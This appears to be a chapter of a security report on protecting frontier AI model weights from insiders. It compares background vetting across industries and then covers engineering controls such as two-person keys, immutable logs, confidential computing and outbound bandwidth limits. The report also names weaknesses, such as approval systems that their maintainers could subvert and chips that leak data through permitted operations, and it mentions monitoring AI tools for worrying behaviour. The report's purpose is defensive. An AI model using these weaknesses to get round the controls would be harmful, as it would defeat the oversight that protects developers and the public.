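Unlike NSA's administrators, who worked for the government or its cleared contractors, most people who run power stations, electricity grids and commercial data centres work for private companies and never see a classified document. US authorities still require background checks on many of them because of what they could do with their access. Nuclear plants must check their network administrators more often than most other staff. Electricity companies check administrators the same way as everyone else with access. The Defense Department's latest guide for cloud companies treats everyone with access as an administrator.

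### Nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses America's civil reactors, and plant operators must follow its access rule, 10 CFR 73.56. According to the commission's *Access Authorization*, the agency put more emphasis on staff trustworthiness after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The current rule, in eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, covers everyone who can enter a plant's protected areas without an escort. It also covers anyone who could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness "by electronic means", on site or remotely. An administrator who could do this from home therefore goes through the same programme as a technician who works beside the reactor.

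Before granting access, the company confirms the applicant's identity, uses their fingerprints to check their criminal record, reviews their full credit history and questions their employers. The employment check normally goes back three years and must include every employer from the most recent year. If an employer does not answer within three business days, the company must confirm the job through another source. Referees cannot be close relatives or members of the applicant's household, which would have excluded Snowden's mother as a referee.

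Every applicant also takes a standardised psychological test. The rule sets stricter requirements for people in certain critical jobs, including those with administrative control over the plant's important computers and networks. It names network administrators and the IT staff who secure the networks. The stricter requirements also apply to security managers, people who approve access, armed guards and reactor operators.

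| Check | Most staff with unescorted access | Administrators and other critical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical interview at the start | Only if the test raises a concern | Always |
| New criminal and credit checks | Within five years | Within three years, or sooner if the company decides |
| New psychological assessment | Not routinely required | Within five years |

Nuclear plants give administrators deeper and more frequent checks, but do not give them priority in screening. The company must consider all the required information before granting anyone unescorted access, so a plant with too few investigators would have to keep both new administrators and new reactor operators waiting.

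A "reviewing official" at the company makes the decision, rather than a government adjudicator. Rejected applicants can learn the reasons, submit more information and ask for an impartial internal review, but they cannot have access during the review. Other plants must not let them in, even with an escort, or let them operate important systems, even under supervision, until they complete the full vetting process. The people who handle vetting files must also pass checks, and each company must audit its programme about every two years.

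Between checks, the plant relies heavily on colleagues, who train every year to recognise worrying behaviour and must report it. The reviewing official then reassesses the person using everything the company knows about them. This reassessment might have exposed the pattern in Teixeira's behaviour, but only if his superiors had reported it.

The periodic checks are much narrower than the initial investigation. They do not require the company to question former employers again, so they could miss a record like the one Snowden left at the CIA.

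#### The proposal to reduce the checks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would reduce several of these checks. Companies would still review an applicant's credit history but would no longer have to repeat the review. Citing operating experience, the agency argues that repeat credit checks add little and that new criminal-record checks and observation by colleagues are more effective. Supervisors who see someone regularly would no longer have to complete an annual review of that person.

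Plants could also check some records less often if they joined a government monitoring service such as the FBI's Rap Back. Rap Back keeps the fingerprints of people who have passed a background check and alerts the subscriber to new criminal activity. It provides limited continuous vetting of private employees and would not reveal their debts or foreign contacts.

The agency's judgement about credit checks deserves some weight because it has years of experience with them. However, it made the proposal under a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. It estimates that the whole package, which mostly does not concern vetting, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected that the package would weaken protection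 against terrorist attacks and that its clear aim was to save reactor owners money. That criticism was about the package as a whole, not the changes to credit checks.

### The electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the electricity industry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies NERC for this work (FERC, 2026) and makes the standards mandatory by approving them. Utilities that break them can face large fines.

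NERC's *CIP-004-7* requires utilities to carry out a "personnel risk assessment" of anyone with authorised electronic access, or unescorted physical access, to the grid's more important computer systems. The utility confirms the person's identity and checks their criminal record for the past seven years, including everywhere they lived for at least six months. If it cannot complete the search, it does as much as possible and records why it could not finish. It sets its own criteria for judging the results and repeats the assessment every seven years. Contractors must pass an equivalent assessment.

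The standard is much less demanding than the nuclear rule. It requires no credit check, psychological test, references or questions to former employers, and it does not put administrators in a separate category. If a foreign intelligence service recruited an administrator a year after an assessment, the next assessment might be six years away and would look only for a criminal record.

The standard is stricter about managing access. Every quarter, the utility must confirm that each person with active access is authorised to have it, and at least every 15 months it must confirm that each account's permissions are correct and necessary. These checks would have helped the NSA in 2013. When a utility dismisses someone, it must remove their unescorted physical access and remote access within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule addresses a large part of the known sabotage risk, since most of the saboteurs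 in Keeney and colleagues' study were former staff.

In defined emergencies, a utility can allow access without the usual authorisation and training, which carries the same risks as "break glass" access at an AI developer.

Virtualisation, which lets one physical computer run several simulated ones, may also change which employees need the closest attention, because an administrator of the underlying software may be able to control all the simulated computers. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) reported that FERC had approved eleven revised standards that help utilities use virtualisation and will apply from April 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) advised utilities to include the virtualisation software's management interfaces in their access controls, and listed CIP-004 among the standards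 that the changes particularly affect.

### Cloud companies and the "digital escorts"

The Defense Department runs many of its systems on cloud services from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. A contract clause requires these companies to meet the security requirements in a department guide, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services* (2022). The guide sorts cloud services into Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret.

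The 2016 edition of DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* already had sections on grading jobs at cloud companies and investigating the people who held them. The January 2025 edition (DoD, 2025) also had a section on personnel requirements.

In July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain the US Defense Department's systems. The department restricted foreigners' access to its sensitive data, but Microsoft's engineers were spread around the world. For nearly a decade, the company had therefore used "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. An engineer in China worked out what a system needed, and an escort in the United States entered the commands.

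ProPublica found that escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether a command was malicious. Some were former military personnel with little programming experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage. Microsoft said the arrangement complied with government requirements. ProPublica did not report any theft or sabotage through the arrangement, but it might well have gone unnoticed where escorts could not recognise a harmful command.

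An engineer with no US clearance chose the commands. The government had vetted the escort who ran them, but the escort did not understand them, so the arrangement did not provide two-person control. An AI developer could make the same mistake if a vetted administrator routinely ran scripts from unvetted colleagues without being able to assess them.

Microsoft announced within days that it would stop using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud systems. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the practice was over and ordered an outside audit of Microsoft's programme. The department then barred cloud companies from using staff in China for this work. In December 2025, President Trump signed a law that prohibits people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from accessing the department's cloud systems.

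These changes dealt mostly with where people worked, but a new edition of the guide, dated 30 June 2026, changed whom the government must investigate. According to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a blog post by InfusionPoints, a company that helps cloud providers prepare for assessments, the guide now counts all of a provider's staff with access to the relevant systems as administrators. At Impact Levels 4, 5 and 6, they need at least a Tier 3 investigation, the kind the government uses for Secret clearances. An escort can accompany a cleaner or delivery driver who has no electronic access, but cannot substitute for vetting an engineer.

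The rule on escorts would prevent an arrangement like the one in the Microsoft affair, although InfusionPoints did not link this edition to that affair. InfusionPoints also noted that providers still have to interpret what counts as access, and that a broad reading could cover developers, analysts, outside suppliers and on-call staff as well as people with root access.

The broad definition makes it harder for providers to hide risky access behind harmless job titles, but it also requires more clearance investigations. A hypothetical provider might have 150 people in its privileged groups and another 1,500 who can view or support the same systems. Covering everyone would take 1,650 investigations instead of 150. If the government could complete only 300 in a year, it would need a way to decide whom to investigate first.

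InfusionPoints argued that the department should phase in the requirements because providers do not control how quickly the government investigates people. In the meantime, it advised providers to record each gap, set a date for closing it, and agree temporary access with the official who authorises the system. The company has a commercial interest in complicated rules, but its point about delays is reasonable.

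### Vetting administrators in the United Kingdom

The UK vets many private administrators through the same system it uses for civil servants. A company's staff may need clearance to work on a sensitive government contract and, as in the United States, they need a sponsor to get it.

A common level is Security Check, for people who have long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to Secret material. An administrator of a Secret network would usually fit that description, even if the job did not involve reading the documents on it. The government's vetting service examines the applicant's criminal and financial history and checks whether MI5, the domestic security service, has relevant records on them.

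A private employer cannot check MI5's records itself. American nuclear plants get more limited help from the government. They tell the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which maintains the US terrorist watchlist, who has access, but each plant still decides whether to grant access.

### Which features could AI developers adopt?

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, 2025) examines seven US systems for making companies follow security standards, including ones in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It concludes that these systems need a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and ways to enforce the rules. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security.

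This is useful evidence about how to make companies adopt a vetting rule. It does not show that vetting catches dangerous insiders, because a company can complete every required check and still miss one.

The requirements would be the easiest part for an AI developer to copy. It could decide whom to vet based on what their accounts can do, including remotely, as the nuclear rule does. It could check administrators more often than other staff, vet the people who handle vetting files, and let rejected employees challenge mistakes. It could also adopt the grid's quarterly access checks and its 24-hour limit for removing access from people it dismisses. None of these measures requires access to government intelligence.

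Mitch and colleagues also recommend proportionality, matching requirements to a company's risk and its capacity to meet them. They apply it to companies, but it also supports giving administrators deeper checks than staff who could do less harm. But if an AI developer reassigned many engineers at once, as OpenAI reportedly did, finishing every check before granting access could cause serious delays.

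Nuclear companies must share information with one another about people they have refused access. This practice would be harder for AI developers to copy. If they did the same, they could stop a rejected administrator from simply moving to a competitor. But the frontier AI industry has few employers, so one mistaken decision could keep someone out of most of it. An appeal handled only by the company that made the mistake might not be enough protection.

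The greatest difference is in what obliges a company to follow the rules.

| Scheme | Who decides whether someone passes | What obliges the company to comply |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | The plant's reviewing official | A reactor licence and federal regulation |
| US electricity grid | The utility | Compulsory standards and fines |
| US defence cloud services | The government | A contract |
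| UK government systems | The government | A contract |

AI developers have no equivalent legal basis for vetting all their administrators. Mitch and colleagues outline three ways to create binding rules: a law that covers all high-risk developers, a condition for selling AI to the federal government, or an industry certification scheme. They expect the law to bring the most security and compliance, but also to burden companies the most. Government purchasing rules would be less burdensome but would apply only to developers that wanted government business.

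Their fourth option is voluntary cooperation, which could include giving AI developers more access to government vetting programmes. They rate it low for both security and compliance because each company would choose whether to take part. It could still be valuable to companies that wanted it, because government investigators might find things that a private screening firm could not.

Voluntary vetting is easy to postpone. If a nuclear plant misses the deadline for repeating an administrator's checks, it must withdraw that person's access until it completes them. An AI developer that had only promised to repeat the checks could leave the access in place, especially if a training run depended on the administrator.

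## What can vetting detect in an administrator, and what does it miss?

Vetting works best on existing facts that someone other than the applicant can confirm, such as a name, a conviction, a debt or a previous job. It is much less reliable for predicting what someone will do later, because an administrator who honestly passes at 28 may be bitter, broke or frightened at 35 and have a motive that investigators could not have found earlier.

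### False identities and the North Korean IT workers

The best argument for basic checks is North Korea's practice of earning money by placing skilled IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes one such operation, which ran from about 2021 to October 2024. The conspirators used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. They raised over $5 million for the North Korean government and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. A judge sentenced one American organiser to nine years in prison and another to seven years and eight months.

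The employers sent work laptops to addresses they thought were their new employees' homes. Accomplices in the United States kept hundreds of these laptops in their own houses and attached devices that let somebody overseas operate them, so the worker appeared to be logging in from an American address. In early 2024, an overseas conspirator used this method to open files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the stolen data was subject to export controls on military technology.

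Other prosecutions show how common the fraud has become. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* describes a single case involving 68 stolen identities and 309 US businesses. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*, a man from Kyiv received five years for selling stolen identities to North Koreans who used them to get work at 40 US companies. CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports on two more men, whose separate schemes affected almost 70 companies. These counts may include some employers more than once, and they exclude undiscovered schemes.

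An ordinary background check can miss an applicant who uses a stolen identity, because the screening firm looks up a real American and finds a clean record. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer after four video interviews and a clear background check. The company found out when he began loading malicious software onto his new laptop.

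The employer therefore has to confirm that the applicant is the person described in the records. It can take fingerprints, check identity documents face to face, and require new staff to collect their laptops in person. These steps are cheap for a few hundred administrators and would disrupt the scheme whatever the worker's motive. Prosecutors did not say how many of the North Koreans had administrator access, and most seem to have wanted wages. But a state that can place a programmer this way could also try to place an administrator.

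### Concealed history, debts and foreign ties

Once investigators have confirmed who an applicant is, they can check the applicant's story against the records. They may find a conviction the applicant left out, or a former employer who gives a different reason for why the job ended. The failures in Snowden's reinvestigation were lapses in this routine checking.

Financial checks can end a spy's access to secrets even when nobody suspects spying. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, volunteered to work for the Soviet Union in 1988. Two years later, investigators reviewing his clearance noticed his debts but not his spying, and the Army took away his access. He resigned in 1991, and the FBI did not catch him until 1998.

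Foreign ties are harder to check, because investigators often depend on what the person declares. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor who specialised in cyber defence, held a Top Secret clearance and had to report his foreign contacts. Herbig recounts that in 2011 Bishop began a relationship with a Chinese graduate student and disguised her on his disclosure forms by giving her a man's name. He passed her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defence.

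A foreign intelligence service can also help its recruits hide their ties. Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, was already working for Cuba when her intelligence career began. In 1985 she travelled to Cuba for training via Madrid and Prague, on false passports. A check of her travel under her own name would have shown a trip to Spain.

Pressure on relatives abroad is even harder to detect. An investigator can establish that an administrator has parents in an authoritarian country, but not whether a state security officer will threaten them in three years. The administrator may be the only person at the company who knows about the threat. Refusing everyone with relatives in such countries would reduce the risk, but it would also exclude many loyal engineers and do nothing about threats to relatives at home. In *Control & Computer Security*, Kelly,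 the former FBI agent, remarked that it is convenient when a new hire has never left the country. Such a person is easier to investigate but not necessarily more trustworthy.

### Motives that form after the checks

Most known insiders turned against their employers after joining, according to *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which compares human insiders with AI systems that might behave like them. Martin used to run the British government's agency for protective security. He and Mercer accept that a few personality traits, such as narcissism, are associated with a slightly higher risk, but they call the evidence on the origins of insider risk "flimsy" and write that practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors.

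The ages of American spies fit this account. Of those in Herbig's study who began spying in 1990 or later, only 16 per cent were in their twenties when they began, and more than half were 40 or older. Age is an imperfect guide to how long someone has held a clearance, and many of these people had no clearance when they began spying. Still, for most of them, a check at the start of a first job after graduation would have come many years too early.

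In *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, another PERSEREC study, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) looked for warning signs among 83 people who were arrested between late 1985 and 2017 and convicted of removing Defense Department material without permission. They compared each person's conduct before arrest with 75 disqualifying factors from the government's 13 guidelines for deciding on clearances. The ten most common factors concerned foreign influence, foreign preference, personal conduct and the handling of protected information. Money problems, alcohol and drugs were among the least common, although money was the most common motive.

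These results suggest that a credit check would have missed many of the people who stole for money, because a thief can want more money without being in debt. However, the results come from public sources, which may not mention a person's debts. Some of the common signs may also have been part of the crime, since taking secrets home for a foreign government is itself mishandling protected information.

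Jaros and colleagues had better results with a method from violence prevention, which looks for worrying remarks, planning, major life events and concern among other people. At least one such sign appeared in 65 of the 83 cases. Nearly a quarter of the offenders told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing, and in 32 cases other people noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest.

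The study had no comparison group of loyal employees, so it can't show how well these signs predict a theft. Many loyal people get divorced or complain about a demotion. The signs still seem more useful than the clearance guidelines for deciding whom to talk to, partly because colleagues can notice them as they happen.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Finding a few disloyal people in a large loyal workforce is difficult, partly for mathematical reasons. The best-known illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of the test that many US security agencies use to screen their staff. An examiner asks questions while a polygraph measures the person's heart rate and other bodily responses, then infers from those responses whether the person is lying.

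The review committee imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It gave the polygraph an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfection, and considered this better than real screening could achieve. An agency can set the test to catch most spies or to spare most loyal employees, with these results:

| How the agency sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
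|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the first setting, only one in 200 employees who fail the test is a spy. With the second, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. An agency could classify 99.9 per cent correctly by passing everybody, without catching any spies.

The National Research Council based its view of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies, all of them about specific incidents and most of them mock crimes. It concluded that in such cases the polygraph detects lies at rates well above chance but well below perfection. Screening is harder because the examiner has to ask vague questions about a whole career, not a specific question such as whether somebody took a particular file home yesterday. The committee called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically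 weak". It also worried that serious spies would learn to beat the test. Herbig notes that the training Montes received in Cuba included practice polygraphs.

The Energy Department later cut the number of employees subject to polygraph testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. This concentrated testing on the most sensitive posts, which is also the reason for vetting administrators first. At the committee's more sensitive setting, 2,000 to 2,500 tests would still produce about 320 to 400 false alarms. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but a failed test becomes stronger evidence of spying only if spies are more common in the smaller group.

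### One disloyal administrator among 500

The same arithmetic applies to a single company. In an example with invented figures, an AI developer has 500 administrators, one of whom is disloyal. Its vetting flags half of all disloyal people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of loyal ones.

The process will flag about 25 of the 499 loyal administrators (499 × 0.05) and has an even chance of flagging the disloyal one, so anyone it flags has only about a 2 per cent chance of being disloyal (0.5 ÷ 25.5). Passing isn't very informative either, because it lowers an administrator's chance of being the disloyal one only from one in 500 to about one in 950.

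Whether this process is worth having depends on what the company does about the people it flags. Suppose further investigation would clear 90 per cent of the loyal people flagged, but also 20 per cent of the disloyal ones. Suppose also that close supervision, such as requiring a second person to approve every sensitive command, would stop a disloyal administrator 70 per cent of the time.

| What the company does with people it flags | Loyal administrators dismissed | Chance of stopping the disloyal one |
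|---|---|---|
| Dismisses them all | About 25 | 50% |
| Investigates further and dismisses those it cannot clear | 2 or 3 | 40% |
| Keeps them all under closer supervision | None | 35% |

Dismissal stops the disloyal administrator most often, but the company has to dismiss 5 per cent of its administrators for an even chance of doing so. Dismissal might also give people a new reason to attack the company. Most of the saboteurs in Keeney and colleagues' study had already left their employers, and 25 unfairly dismissed people who know the company's systems are a risk.

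Supervision looks weaker in the table, but its false alarms do much less harm, so the company can use a more sensitive process. If it accepted false alarms for 15 per cent of loyal administrators to flag 75 per cent of disloyal ones, it would supervise about 75 loyal people and stop the disloyal one 52.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.7). That is slightly better than dismissing everyone flagged by the stricter process, and nobody loses a job by mistake. The main drawbacks would be the supervisors' time and the resentment of people who guessed why they were being watched.

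The National Research Council similarly advised agencies, if they used polygraph screening at all, to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, not as grounds for action against the employee. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the committee pointed out that no such second test exists for the polygraph. The example may therefore overstate how reliable the follow-up investigation would be.

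The example also assumes that the company does not change how it treats the 475 or so people who pass. If managers took a pass as proof of loyalty and relaxed other controls, a disloyal administrator who passed would be more dangerous than one who had never been checked. The committee gave the same warning about overconfidence in the polygraph.

### Does continuous vetting do better?

Continuous vetting partly solves the problem of timing, as DCSA's early discovery of the fugitive showed. According to Walsh and colleagues, enrolled people must also complete an updated questionnaire every five years and report certain changes and possible risks involving themselves or others.

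There is little public evidence on how well vetting works. Individual successes do not show what share of disloyal people vetting catches, or how many loyal people it flags for each disloyal person it catches.

The government also cannot easily test the vetting system. Kelly contrasted vetting with airport security, where officials can send a hidden weapon through a checkpoint and see whether the staff find it. Trying to tempt randomly chosen employees into selling secrets would be expensive and highly unusual, and he thought investigators would need reasonable suspicion first.

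In Herbig's study, 37 per cent of spies who began before 1980 continued for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began in 1990 or later. Continuous vetting can explain little of this decline, since the study ends in 2015, before the government had introduced it widely.

Repeated checks also produce repeated false alarms. If the process in the example ran once a year, and its mistakes about loyal people were independent each time, it would wrongly flag about 113 of the 499 at least once in five years. The chance of catching the disloyal administrator in that time would probably be lower than the 97 per cent (1 − 0.5^5) that five independent checks would give, because a spy with no debts, arrests or suspicious travel can pass every year for the same reason. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while living lavishly and selling documents to the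 Soviet Union and East Germany.

### Are administrators harder to vet than other staff?

Administrators are no harder to vet through outside records than anyone else, because root access at an AI developer does not let them change a court file, a credit report or a border record. They can be harder to vet through the employer's own records. To notice odd working hours, unusual downloads or a series of complaints, a company depends on its logs and personnel systems, which some administrators can read or alter.

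Administrators are also harder to judge because their normal work can look like theft. If software for detecting unusual behaviour wrongly flagged 10 per cent of loyal administrators instead of 5 per cent, and caught only a quarter of disloyal ones, the company in the example would have about 50 false alarms and a three in four chance of missing the disloyal administrator.

Security staff may have access to the vetting process. An investigator could open their own file and see which colleague reported them and which questions remain unanswered. Even without the file, they may know how large an unexplained payment must be to prompt questions. Nathan Laatsch, who offered secrets to a foreign government, worked in his agency's insider threat division.

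Kelly recommended keeping the insider-threat team somewhat independent of the security department, much as a company separates its auditors from the managers they audit. An AI developer could go further and store vetting files on a system that its own administrators do not run. The developer would still have to vet the people who ran that system, but they would be few and would have no access to the model weights.

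### Deterrence and permission to monitor

Counts of the insiders caught by vetting omit any whom it deters from applying. Martin and Mercer say deterrence aims to discourage hostile people from trying to join and to make existing staff feel that they would be caught. An applicant using a false name may well prefer an employer that does not take fingerprints. The National Research Council thought that even the polygraph probably had some value in deterring people and prompting admissions, because these effects depend on what people believe about the test, not on its accuracy.

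The size of vetting's deterrent effect is unknown because nobody can count the people who decided not to apply. The effect is probably strongest against opportunists, since a foreign state can look for a recruit with a clean record or approach somebody who has already passed.

Fear of a check can also prompt the crime that vetting is meant to prevent. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, had fallen into debt after his marriage failed. He expected that his next reinvestigation would uncover the debts and that he would lose his clearance and his job, so in 1984 he tried to sell secrets about stealth aircraft to the Soviet Union, but the buyers were FBI agents. If he had expected help with his debts instead of dismissal, he might have told his employer about them.

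During vetting, an employer can also ask an applicant for a sensitive post to agree in writing to further checks, monitoring at work and a duty to report foreign contacts. The employer can then act on a breach of that agreement without proving espionage. If Bishop's employer had discovered the false name on his form, it would have had grounds to suspend his access before it knew what he had told his companion. Private employers could ask for consent to monitoring without vetting anybody, where the law allows it, but the request is easier to justify for a clearly defined sensitive post.

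A duty to report is also the most practical answer to threats against an administrator's relatives, because the administrator may be the only person who can tell the company. Few people will report a threat if they expect to lose their jobs. A developer could promise that anyone who does will keep the same pay and be moved to work without privileged access while the authorities investigate.

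## How far can engineering controls replace vetting?

Engineering controls limit what any administrator can do, so unlike vetting, they don't rely on predicting how a particular person will behave. The limits apply equally to a spy, a resentful engineer and an impostor with a stolen password, even if the company hasn't detected them. Good controls can remove most of the powers that make administrators dangerous, but someone has to run each control, and that role gives them power.

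### Permissions that expire

Under just-in-time access, administrators have few special permissions from day to day. An engineer who needs to repair a storage server requests access to it and cites the fault report. Software checks the request against the company's rules, or a colleague approves it. The engineer then receives a credential that works only on that server and expires after a set time, such as an hour.

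Just-in-time access removes administrators' freedom to look around. Snowden's job let him search colleagues' network drives on any working day. With just-in-time access, he would have had to give a reason for opening each drive, and each request would have left a record. A stolen password is also less useful if the account has no special permissions most of the time.

However, a disloyal engineer also has real repairs to do, and can request access for them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" to include both people with permanent access to systems that process model weights and people who can request time-limited access. By that definition, a company that replaced all permanent access with temporary access would have the same number of sophisticated insiders.

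### Two people for one action

Two-person control can depend on a written procedure, as in NSA's machine rooms, or on software that blocks a command until a second authorised person approves it. Software takes less of the second person's time, because they can approve from another desk and then return to other work.

Thiergart and colleagues name two ways to enforce the two-person rule in their draft standard. In the simpler one, a program holds the command until both people approve it, but whoever maintains the program or its list of approvers could undermine this check. The other splits a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

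Suppose K is the key that decrypts the weights, written as a string of ones and zeros. The system generates a random string A of the same length and calculates B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they match. One person holds A and another holds B. Together they can recover the key, because A ⊕ B = K, but either string alone reveals nothing about it. An administrator with root access to the storage server would find only an encrypted file. The machine that combines the strings holds the complete key while it is in use, so that machine needs its own protection.

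Thiergart and colleagues write that two-person control is particularly important "given the limitations of private-sector vetting" against sophisticated adversaries. But they require at least one of the two people to be a custodian, someone in the top tier of the SL5 Task Force's private vetting scheme, so their design still relies on vetting.

### Records that administrators cannot rewrite

To stop administrators from hiding their actions, a company can make every machine send its log entries immediately to a separate system. Machines can add entries there but cannot change or delete them, and the team that runs the system has no access to the training cluster. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next.

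A separate log helps the company discover a theft sooner if somebody reads the entries, but it does not prevent one. Anthropic's monitoring of its AI coding tool, Claude Code, gives an idea of the volume. According to the February report, another AI model checked a sample of the tool's actions and flagged about 10,000 a week. More software filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. A system that monitored administrators rather than an AI tool would need similar filtering, and the people who adjusted the filter would decide what the investigators saw.

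### Hardware that shuts out the operator

Ordinary encryption leaves the weights readable while a program is using them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip, which the machine's operator cannot read.

Thiergart and colleagues want the manufacturer to embed a secret identity key in each AI chip. At startup, the chip would measure its firmware (its built-in software) and sign the result with a protected key, producing a statement called an attestation. The system that holds the weights would check the attestation and send them only to a genuine chip running approved firmware. The chip would block the host computer from the relevant memory while it decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts the results. The links between chips would also be encrypted.

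This would stop someone with root access to the host from reading the weights or other data from its memory, or overriding the chip's settings, though they could still switch the machine off. The company would have to trust the chip's designers and manufacturer instead. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who altered the chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection.

### A limit on outbound data

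Model weights are much larger than most of the outputs people need from a model, so a company can physically limit how much data leaves by putting a device on the network connection. Because the limit is in separate hardware, an administrator of the training machines cannot raise it with a command.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it at 10 gigabits a second takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds.

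| Outbound speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 32 kilobytes a second | About a year |

These times are for a thief who can use the whole connection. If normal work used 90 per cent of a limit of one megabyte a second, the thief would need 116 days to send the model out over the rest. A smaller model, or one stored at lower precision, would take less time, so the company should base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing.

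Eleven days is enough time to stop a theft only if someone notices it. Thiergart and colleagues want a limit low enough to prevent theft even if nobody notices, but they don't specify a figure. A very low limit would restrict ordinary work. At roughly four bytes of text per token, one megabyte a second carries about 250,000 tokens a second, while 32 kilobytes a second carries about 8,000. If each user received 50 tokens a second, an invented figure, the lower limit would serve only 160 people at once. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or combining results before sending them out.

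The limit does not protect a secret that fits in a few lines of code, and it does not stop anyone from damaging a model in place. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the company needs.

### The SL5 Task Force's design

The SL5 Task Force's draft of March 2026 is the fullest published design that combines these controls. It puts work on model weights in isolated enclaves that run only tested and signed code. Each enclave occupies a single site and sits inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world.

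The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so an engineer could not log in and experiment with a fix. A new repair script would first need to be tested and signed. This would remove much of an administrator's power to change software on many machines. Researchers could still try out less thoroughly reviewed code elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few permissions.

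The draft adds physical limits to these technical ones. Only custodians may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Metal-shielded racks block electromagnetic signals that a capable spy could otherwise record from the computers.

The design depends partly on hardware that did not exist when the Task Force published it. Besides the weaknesses in Nvidia's Blackwell chips described earlier, Thiergart and colleagues found that current products could not stop someone from leaking data by combining operations that are each permitted. They point to two possible solutions. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip's firmware check that tasks run in an approved order. A company could instead merge many small operations into larger programs and verify each program as a whole, which would not require the chip maker's help but might complicate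 the software.

They do not know whether either approach is practical for training and research, or whether suitable chips will arrive in time. Manufacturers have to include security features before they finalise a chip's design, so an AI developer that wants those features in 2028 has to request them years ahead.

The acknowledgements list senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but state that those listed do not necessarily endorse the contents. The draft is preliminary, covers only measures with long lead times, and describes a target system that no one has built.

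### What AI developers say they have

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls under its ASL-3 standard, which applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The controls included a requirement that two people approve access to model weights, and "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth.

The February 2026 report describes ten controls. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and systems that hold weights accept logins only from approved company devices. Other controls prevent staff from saving weights outside the company's security perimeter and collect logs centrally. Bandwidth limits are meant to make theft slower and easier to detect, not infeasible. The company's description does not include the speed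 they allow, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

Some of these measures are mainly useful against outsiders. Requiring administrators to log in every hour limits what a thief can do with a stolen session, but a disloyal administrator can log in again. Anthropic's report excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 security is meant to withstand, because stopping them would require investment "beyond what we've currently achieved". That exclusion covers most of the administrators a vetting scheme would prioritize.

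Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated in October 2026, set a January 2027 target for keeping central records of all critical AI development, which AI tools would search for worrying behaviour by people and AI models. The company had also built prototypes to test how much productivity it would lose by running its main work under extreme security, though it had mostly left physical security aside. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Another prototype checks that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, which would make it harder for a saboteur to swap or alter the model unnoticed.

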